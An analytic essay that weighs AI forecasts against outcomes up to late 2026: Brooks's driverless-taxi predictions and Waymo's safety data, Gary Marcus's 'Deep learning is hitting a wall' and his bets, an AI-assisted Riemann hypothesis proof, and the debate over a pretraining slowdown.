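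Several of his predictions have held up well. He said driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025, and at the end of 2024 Waymo served three. He also said no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did. He was too optimistic in predicting that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and he now seriously doubts that forecast.

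Brooks underestimated how soon Waymo would succeed. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service with fixed stops would open in a major city before 2021, and Waymo opened its service around Phoenix in October 2020. That service covered suburbs, so whether he was wrong by a few months depends on what counts as the city. He was further off in predicting that, before 2032, no driverless service in a major city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

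He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking that prediction wrong. It covers achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies had promised. He did this because Waymo's cars can ask people in a control room for advice when they are stuck. This is a real difference from the original promise, but his 2018 prediction did not mention remote advisers, and he introduced the category only after the service existed.

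In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks dropped his yearly tables and scored several predictions early, including that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counted cars with remote advisers, which made the prediction easier to refute, but still declared that it would hold. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not see how it would grow fivefold in a year. By late October Waymo was in 15 cities, so it would need to more than triple that number, which still looks unlikely.

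But he kept the 2032 date for San Francisco-style service. If remote advice no longer disqualifies a taxi in the 50-city prediction, it probably shouldn't disqualify one in this prediction either. His better argument is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off at his door.

The form of Brooks's predictions also makes his record look better. "No earlier than 2028" stays correct however late the event comes, and unlike people in forecasting tournaments, he gives no probabilities. A skeptic who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a nearly perfect record for decades. Brooks's dates deserve credit because they were much closer to events than the executives' dates, and because they were late enough that he could be wrong, as he was in one important case when the event came before his date.

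### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025. It was growing faster than Brooks expected but more slowly than it had hoped in February, when it planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. In China, Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025. Amazon's Zoox serves small areas of two American cities. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that Tesla's taxis still had a human in a front seat or in a car following behind.

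The best evidence about safety concerns Waymo, because other American operators do not publish how far they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places. It left out minor scrapes that people would not normally report. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. But Collision Repair Mag reported that this figure covers only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes, so a single crash could reverse the result.

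Other methods give similar results. Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, in a peer-reviewed study summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer vehicles do not explain most of the advantage.

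Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its data imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The distance is almost exactly what the formula requires for a car that has never been involved in a death. But Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to judge them. The American death rate also includes rural highways, while Waymo's safety comparison covers only city streets. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is very good, but the evidence about deaths is still incomplete.

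None of these comparisons measures how well the cars cope without human help. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for human confirmation at many junctions. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stopped taxis blocked intersections across the city. In May 2026 the company stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and it resumed at the end of July.

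Brooks wrote in January 2026 that driverless cars were believed to need remote help every few miles. California's figures suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars made 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The figure may omit advice that cars received without stopping. Hubbard also found that the cars had no rider aboard for 48 per cent of their miles, up from 41 per cent in the previous quarter.

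Empty miles and human helpers cost money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo described itself in February as "scaling a commercial reality". Brooks grants that the company has a good chance, but expects the whole American effort to stop if Waymo and Zoox both fail. The dispute has mostly shifted from whether a car can drive itself through a city to whether it can do so at a profit.

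### The three questions for driverless cars

The optimists' predictions were easy to test because they specified dates, places and numbers of cars, and nearly all of them failed. Brooks also gave dates, but he didn't decide how much human help would disqualify a success until Waymo had one. He now says the rate of human intervention will determine whether the business is profitable, but he has not said what rate would be low enough.

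Ford, General Motors and Uber changed their plans and accepted large losses. Musk mostly replaced each missed date with another. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 taxis in Austin by the end of that year, and in November he spoke of doubling a fleet that had started with about 30 cars. Brooks relaxed one definition in his opponents' favor, kept his 2032 date, and still says his predictions have been slightly too optimistic overall.

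Optimists usually argued that only their timing was off, a defense Tetlock had catalogued. This was largely true for Waymo, where more driving and better software produced taxis that crash less often than people do. It has not yet been true of private cars that can drive anywhere, which many of the promises described. Skeptics pointed to the long tail, which correctly implied slow expansion and odd failures like the one during the power cut. But it gave no reason to think the cars would never be safe enough to carry passengers, and those who took Cruise's suspension as the end of the technology were proved wrong within a year.

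## Gary Marcus and "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, sees the long tail that slowed driverless cars as one case of a general weakness in deep learning. Deep learning, the dominant method in AI since 2012, trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Marcus has argued since 2001 that such networks are not enough on their own. He thinks AI also needs symbols, which are codes that stand for things, and explicit rules for operating on them. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than its predecessor. Critics have since treated the essay as a famous mistake, while Marcus has treated it as a successful prediction. Each side can find support in the essay because some of its claims were much stronger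 than others.

### The claim in 2018 and 2022

In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning but did not want researchers to abandon it. He compared it to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and denied only that it was a "universal solvent".

Marcus was harsher four years later in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in 2022. He began with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

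Much of the essay describes errors made by the AI systems of the day. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a story about a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. A Tesla had failed to recognize a stop sign because a person was holding it in the middle of the road. Language models also struggled with arithmetic. Marcus concluded that deep learning suited jobs where errors do little harm, such as finding a photograph of a rabbit, but could not yet be trusted to read X-rays or drive cars.

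He then turned to the popular remedy of making the networks bigger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's error in predicting the next word to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Marcus objected that a model could keep getting better at predicting the next word without understanding more. He also pointed out that the formulas describe past results and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Citing DeepMind's finding that models larger than GPT-3 improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits".

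Marcus proposed a hybrid, now usually called a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit rules, code or logic. A program given the rule x = y + 2 gets the right answer for any y, while a network that has learned from examples approximates the rule and may fail on unfamiliar cases. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play *NetHack*, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for each playthrough. A program made entirely of rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He also pointed to hybrids that already worked, including AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network guides a conventional search through possible moves. Despite the article's title, these examples made him feel optimistic about AI "for the first time in 40 years".

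### How the 2022 claims held up

The essay's specific examples of failure dated fastest. Later models handle the juice story easily, and by 2026 they were solving research problems in mathematics. Marcus's broader complaint, that the systems are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict, has held up better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model scored 50.1 per cent on reading analog clocks, against 90.1 per cent for people, and that AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to learn from their earlier attempts.

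In March 2024, Marcus reviewed his 2022 essay almost line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and rated nearly every claim "still true". But many of them were claims that current systems make stupid errors, and a claim like that stays true until the last error disappears. He had given no error rates in 2022, so his ratings would have been the same even if systems had come to fail a tenth as often. He also wrote, incorrectly, that there was still no commercial rollout of driverless cars, when Waymo had been selling driverless rides around Phoenix for more than three years.

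His claim that scaling might already be reaching its limits was premature. Bill Gates has said that OpenAI showed him GPT-4 in August 2022, five months after the essay. A slowdown in pretraining during 2024 and 2025, whatever its size, came too late to confirm a claim about early 2022. Marcus was right that scaling laws are observations and not laws of nature, but someone who expected them to hold for another decade could have agreed with that.

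The essay's strongest claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, is also the hardest to test, because no leading laboratory kept trying scaling alone. From 2024 the leading laboratories also trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, and connected them to search engines and programs that run code. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, published early in 2025, Marcus took this as proof that progress needed new techniques. It does count against the slogan "scale is all you need", but the laboratories were adding these techniques to very large networks, so it doesn't show that size had stopped mattering.

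In the same 2025 post, Marcus made his clearest concession, that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research would work. Deep Research is an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. He added that it still invented figures and got sequences of events wrong, and he judged the essay "bang on" in most other respects.

Marcus conceded less about the title, which most people remember better than the argument. In 2024 he said he would soften it slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. A reader made the usual objection to him, that he had announced a wall in the title and a significant advance followed within about a year. Marcus has responded by restating the thesis. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not get us to AGI (artificial general intelligence). In 2022,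 though, he mentioned AGI only in passing and wrote mostly about trust and comprehension. A machine can become far more capable without reaching AGI, so GPT-4 is little evidence against the restated thesis, but it does count against the title. He also told the interviewer that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, although his own 2018 paper had quoted the Google researcher François Chollet using it about deep learning.

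By December 2025, Marcus's argument consisted entirely of the restated thesis. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he described a campaign against the idea that scaling would get "all the way to AGI" and wrote, "I said it would never work. It didn't." For support, he pointed to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, where several leading researchers had voiced similar doubts.

### Whether Claude Code is neurosymbolic

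In 2026 Marcus also cited a success, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as evidence for his position. Claude Code passes a programmer's request to a language model, runs the commands the model generates, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the job is done. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its center, largely one enormous set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He wrote that McCarthy and Minsky would have recognized it at once. In his view, Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a post on May 12, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and called the product's success "complete vindication" for everything he had said since 2001.

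Critics accuse Marcus of moving from a bold claim to a safe one. They remember him saying that large language models were the wrong approach, and they object that a language model with a code interpreter now counts as his idea. In *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning*, he replied that they are "completely lost" about what he had written, which was that deep learning needed a supplement.

The record mostly supports Marcus here. The screwdriver passage dates from 2018, and a definition of "hybrid" that covered AlphaGo in 2022 also covers Claude Code. But he has stretched the word at least once. In 2025 he claimed R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a win for neurosymbolic AI because DeepSeek had used fixed rules to check some of the model's answers during training. Those rules are not part of the finished model. If using them in training is enough to make a model hybrid, then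 every neural network is hybrid, because they all learn by some formula that a programmer wrote.

Marcus's definition of a hybrid was broad from the start. He wrote in 2022 that virtually all the world's software manipulates symbols, so anyone who builds a language model into a useful product will end up with a hybrid, whether or not intelligence itself requires symbols. One reader of his post on Claude Code applied the same reasoning to the simple text matching that OpenAI once used to flag GPT-3's bad outputs. Since hybrids were nearly certain to appear on either view, their appearance is little evidence for one over the other. It does count against those who wanted to do without symbols altogether. Hinton, for example, had told European officials that further investment in symbol-manipulating approaches was "a huge mistake". Marcus (2026) complained in late May that people would soon forget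 they had ever argued this.

The evidence runs against Marcus's remaining claim, that the rules in the harness were the main cause of the improvement. Claude Code had been available for months before programmers noticed a sudden improvement late in 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in November and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, credited a slight improvement in the models that suddenly opened up much harder coding problems. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credited Opus 4.5 in particular, "coupled with the Claude Code harness", the surrounding software that Marcus admires. If the rules were the main cause, the jump should have come when the rules arrived. They surely help, since a model that can run its code and read the error message can find out that it was wrong, but the loop doesn't supply the fix.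 A fair test would put an old model and a new one in the same harness, and then run the new model without it. Marcus's post offered no such comparison.

### Bets and named tests

Marcus has been readier than most skeptics to name tests. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set out the terms. AGI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

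- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not answered their challenge by the time they published. Judging by later forecasts, he might have been wise to accept. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the page for a later wager, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, showed forecasters giving a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. They put the novel at 99 per cent and the proofs at 90. On Manifold, a play-money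 prediction market, traders gave a reasonably bug-free version of the coding test an 80 per cent chance in 2029.

The later wager is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide how many of them AI can do by the end of 2027. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the winner gains only the choice of charity.

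The list favors Marcus. Ordinary adults or professionals can do six of the tasks, such as following a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and converting proofs. Even if AI manages the first six, Brundage needs at least two of these four. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs all eight remaining tasks, including the video game, and Epoch's board game result is a bad sign for that one. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

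The bet is still open, but the situation has changed most for the task about proofs. Davis, who devised it, made it easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. The AI must now formalize 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results found in existing computer libraries or in a limited amount of further reading. This once looked very hard, but by late 2026 AI systems were producing many formal proofs, though mostly of their own results.

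According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the same ten tasks by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but the judges are not due to rule until after 2027. His forecasts for 2029, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions*, are harder to judge. One is that "pure LLMs" will still make stupid errors, while other designs may do better. If he is right that the leading products are already hybrids, there may be no pure LLM left on the market to test.

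These bets concern what AI systems can do by a given date, and hybrid systems count, so none of the bets tests the essay's main argument. If a neurosymbolic system completes eight of the tasks next year, Marcus will lose to Brundage but could still say the essay was right.

### The Riemann proof as a reverse test

Skeptics can point to setbacks in most years, so how they respond to successes is more revealing. AI had several successes in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" and advised readers to check the fine print. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reported that on July 19 an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open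 since 1939 about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed.

Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly that prime numbers are spread out almost as evenly as chance would spread them. More exactly, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the true count of primes up to n differs by little more than the square root of n from the count expected if each whole number x had a probability of 1 ÷ ln(x) of being prime. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the groups that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed it the next day.

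On November 22, Marcus (2026) responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calling the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but giving reasons not to conclude much from it. A gifted mathematician had steered the work. The proof was 250,000 pages long, and he had heard of no new techniques coming from it so far. It relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of "brute force" that led to little else.

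Several of Marcus's details were wrong or soon out of date. The page count came from Alpöge, who admitted the day after Marcus's post that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. By November 26, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Marcus wrote that the collaboration took months. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on October 6 and ends on November 16 (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*), so this proof took about six weeks, although Alpöge and Claude had worked on other mathematics before that. Marcus also wrote that Anthropic's price barely moved after hours and that the news broke just after the stock market closed, but Aaronson had blogged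 about it some two and a half hours before the close.

The point about human help matters more. Alpöge wrote that he had set the direction, by looking for a way to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said one of Claude's suggestions was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. This supports Marcus's statement that the work was a collaboration. Marcus's remark about new techniques is harder to defend, since Alpöge described some in the announcement that Marcus linked to. Alpöge's account also doesn't establish that the model could not have done the work alone, which Marcus offered only as his impression. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the model that settled the Jacobian conjecture in July was working alone, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely"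 that it had found its counterexample by brute force.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker still. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts contracts, though unevenly. Marcus made a better argument in the same post. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof with certainty, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that pass. He said he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and the results of 2026 fit that prediction well. They also fit his 2022 essay, where he listed formal verification among the strengths of symbols.

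In 2026 Marcus described Lean as a special-purpose tool whose success would not carry over to other fields. He did not mention that in 2022 he had made turning proofs into checkable form one of his five benchmarks for AGI. Passing one of the five was never supposed to be enough, so he has not broken his own rule, but he did give this benchmark less weight once machines came close to passing it.

#### The alarmed and the unimpressed

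Eliezer Yudkowsky read the same event as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He argued that earlier in the year, a doubter could fairly ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. A laboratory that tries a thousand problems and announces the ten it solves has shown less than it seems to. Choosing the problem beforehand removes most of that doubt. He expected the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI".

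Yudkowsky quoted none of the people who had named the problem. The canary would also be better evidence if he had said how his fears would have changed had the problem stayed unsolved until, say, 2040. The proof surprised forecasters, who had expected it in the 2030s. It is strong evidence about the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would be dangerous, which was the larger part of his case.

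Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests, since both attribute the success to a machine's ability to check the answer. They disagree about how much other work can be checked this way. Writing faster training code is easy to score, and Yudkowsky's argument requires little more than that. Marcus's doubts about profits are based on work that is harder to score, such as negotiating a contract.

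The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede objected on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. A proof, they argue, lets a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can follow the argument herself. They reject the complete formal proof as the ideal, even though the standard defense of ordinary published proofs, which have gaps and small mistakes, is that somebody could always expand them into one. If a formal proof is so long that nobody can grasp its ideas, they argue, it is missing what made proofs worth having, and mathematicians should insist on proofs that people can understand and share.

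This explains persuasively why many mathematicians were unhappy. Aaronson, who was thrilled by the result, also expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. But the argument is about the proof's value to people, not the machine's ability. The hypothesis is true, and a year earlier nobody could prove it. Mathematicians can fairly call the proof an "empty triumph," but that complaint is a poor guide to forecasting AI. It may also soon be out of date, if the next version improves clarity as much as the 76,000-line version reduced length.

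### What each camp had staked

Marcus did not define a test for the wall in 2022, so people can still argue about whether AI hit it. He made up for this with his offer to Musk and his bet with Brundage, both of which have dates and criteria. Except for Brundage, who accepted steep odds, his opponents in the laboratories committed to less. Before the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that computers able to think and give medical advice were a few years away. A month after it, he mocked the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus says Musk, Yann LeCun and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also ridiculed him, but this did not commit any of them to a date.

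Some doubters did change their minds. In March 2025 Litt made a bet that gave AI only a 25 per cent chance of writing a paper at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030. A year later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet", according to New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026). The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Willison (2026), learned in March that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Marcus has made smaller revisions, to a title and to his estimate of one product. Altman's tone had also changed by 2024, when he talked about a possible plateau and admitted that he did not know how GPT-5 would turn out. The laboratories' plans changed more than their leaders' rhetoric, with investment going into reasoning and tools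 as well as larger models.

Marcus has meanwhile shifted his emphasis. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, focuses on price wars, missing profits and unreliable output. He allows that the systems may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending. The price wars he had warned about since 2023 did happen. His technical explanation correctly implied that laboratories would surround their networks with conventional software and that errors would persist through several generations of models, but it did not imply that those models would be proving famous theorems within five years. The optimists who laughed at "Deep learning is hitting a wall" were right that a great deal of progress was still to come, but none of them still builds systems on the simplest version of their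 view, that size alone would be enough.

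## The pretraining slowdown of 2024 and 2025

Optimists who expected larger models to be better relied on the scaling laws that Kaplan's group at OpenAI published in 2020. These laws concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, larger models predicted text better and were also much more useful. In November 2024, reporters learned that OpenAI's largest model yet had disappointed people inside the company. Over the next year, skeptics said pretraining had hit a wall, and optimists denied it. Neither side had the prediction errors that could have settled the matter, because the leading laboratories rarely shared them until November 2026.

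### What the scaling law predicts

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To measure its error, researchers run it on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

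In its usual form, the scaling law is:

loss = floor + a × C^(−0.05)

C is the computing power used in training and a is a constant. The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what another person will write next. The rest is the reducible loss. The exponent of 0.05 is roughly the one Kaplan's group found in 2020.

Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by 21 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times as much.

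Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90, of which 0.25 is reducible. The scaling law predicts that ten times the computing power would cut the reducible part by about 11 per cent, bringing the total loss down to about 0.873. A manager who has paid ten times as much for a 3 per cent improvement may well feel that something has gone wrong, but small gains are what the law predicts, so they don't show a wall by themselves. Scaling would have hit a wall if a tenfold increase in computing power cut the reducible loss by much less than 11 per cent. To detect that, an observer needs the loss figures and an estimate of the irreducible loss.

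The law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, which is what most people care about. When OpenAI finally published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking AI training, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team saw pretraining as a form of compression, in which a model that predicts unseen text better has found more of the structure behind it. On that view, a slightly lower loss can produce a large change in behavior.

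### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also struggling with their next large models. Both reports relied on unnamed employees, who based their expectations on the previous jump, and neither gave a loss figure.

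Ilya Sutskever's remarks carried more weight because he had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had done as much as anyone to persuade the company to build larger models. He told Reuters on November 11 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off, that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling", and that researchers were now looking for the next thing. In December, at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, he said that pretraining as people knew it "will unquestionably end", because computers keep improving but "we have but one internet". By then he ran a new company that was looking for a different method, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall", while Gary Marcus took the reports as confirmation of what he had written in 2022.

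OpenAI released Orion on February 27, 2025, as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Altman had already announced that it would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning. He called it giant and expensive, and said OpenAI had run out of chips to serve it. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model, and stopped offering GPT-4.5 to them within five months.

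GPT-4.5 was slightly better at prediction than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.903 and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, which means that the probability the model typically gave to the right token rose from 40.5 per cent to 41.6. If OpenAI used ten times the computing power, as many observers assumed, this is about the drop expected from the scaling law if the reducible part of GPT-4o's loss was 0.25. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the loss is irreducible, so the figures don't confirm the law, but they give no reason to think it had failed.

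OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after promising something like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. On the first day, the software that chose between GPT-5's quick and slow versions broke down, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber", and many users demanded GPT-4o back. Reviewers, including Karpf, Mollick and Newport, were divided. Some forecasters later pushed back their AI timelines.

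GPT-5 was hardly a test of scaling, because it did not come from a much larger pretraining run. Many people still read the disappointment with it as a verdict on scaling. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The one large exception, GPT-4.5, came out before GPT-5.

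### Four explanations

Sutskever blamed a shortage of data. The scaling law assumes that developers train larger models on more text, but they had already used most of the good text on the public internet. More computing power would then go into training on the same text again or on worse text.

Others blamed a shortage of chips. A larger model needs more fast memory both in training and in use, and the chips of 2024 ran very large models slowly and at great expense. Systems that join dozens of chips around a large pool of shared memory became available in quantity only in late 2025, and OpenAI waited longer for them than Google or Anthropic did. On this view, the laboratories could have trained bigger models, but offering them to the public would have been too expensive.

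A third group thought that laboratories could improve their models more by spending on reinforcement learning than on further pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Laboratories trained the new reasoning models this way, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In a hypothetical case, suppose a laboratory has spent $100 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much pretraining would cost another $900 million, but ten times as much reinforcement learning would cost only another $9 million. If both improved the model equally, the laboratory would choose reinforcement learning until its cost caught up with that of pretraining.

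Skeptics thought there was a real limit to what a machine can learn by predicting text, and that the industry had reached it. The optimists' and skeptics' explanations led to different expectations for 2026, although hardly anyone wrote them down as forecasts at the time.

| Explanation | Pretraining loss in 2026 | General capability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of data | Flat at every laboratory | Rising only through other methods |
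| Shortage of chips | Falling once the larger systems arrived | Rising faster as models grew |
| Better returns from reinforcement learning | Flat until its cost caught up, then falling | Rising steadily throughout |
| Real ceiling | Flat, whatever anyone spent | Slowing |

### OpenAI opens its books

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wanted laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, posted the same day that the figures supported what he had "kept saying last year", that pretraining was just boring, not plateauing.

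METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. On the fitted lines, the loss dropped by about 0.07 in roughly the three years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after.

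Under the scaling law, if a laboratory multiplies its computing power by the same factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so each drop in the loss is smaller than the last.

The result has several weaknesses. The first is that the test consisted of OpenAI's own code. The researchers had good reason to use it, since a model can't have read it on the internet and memorized it. But a company that puts more code into its training mix will score better on such a test, even if its models haven't improved at predicting other kinds of text. Raschka mentions how much code to include as one of the dull decisions that may still produce gains.

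The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, which the blog Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. A model that reads longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so averages from before and after the change aren't comparable without a correction. The change could distort the slow early slope, but it can't explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

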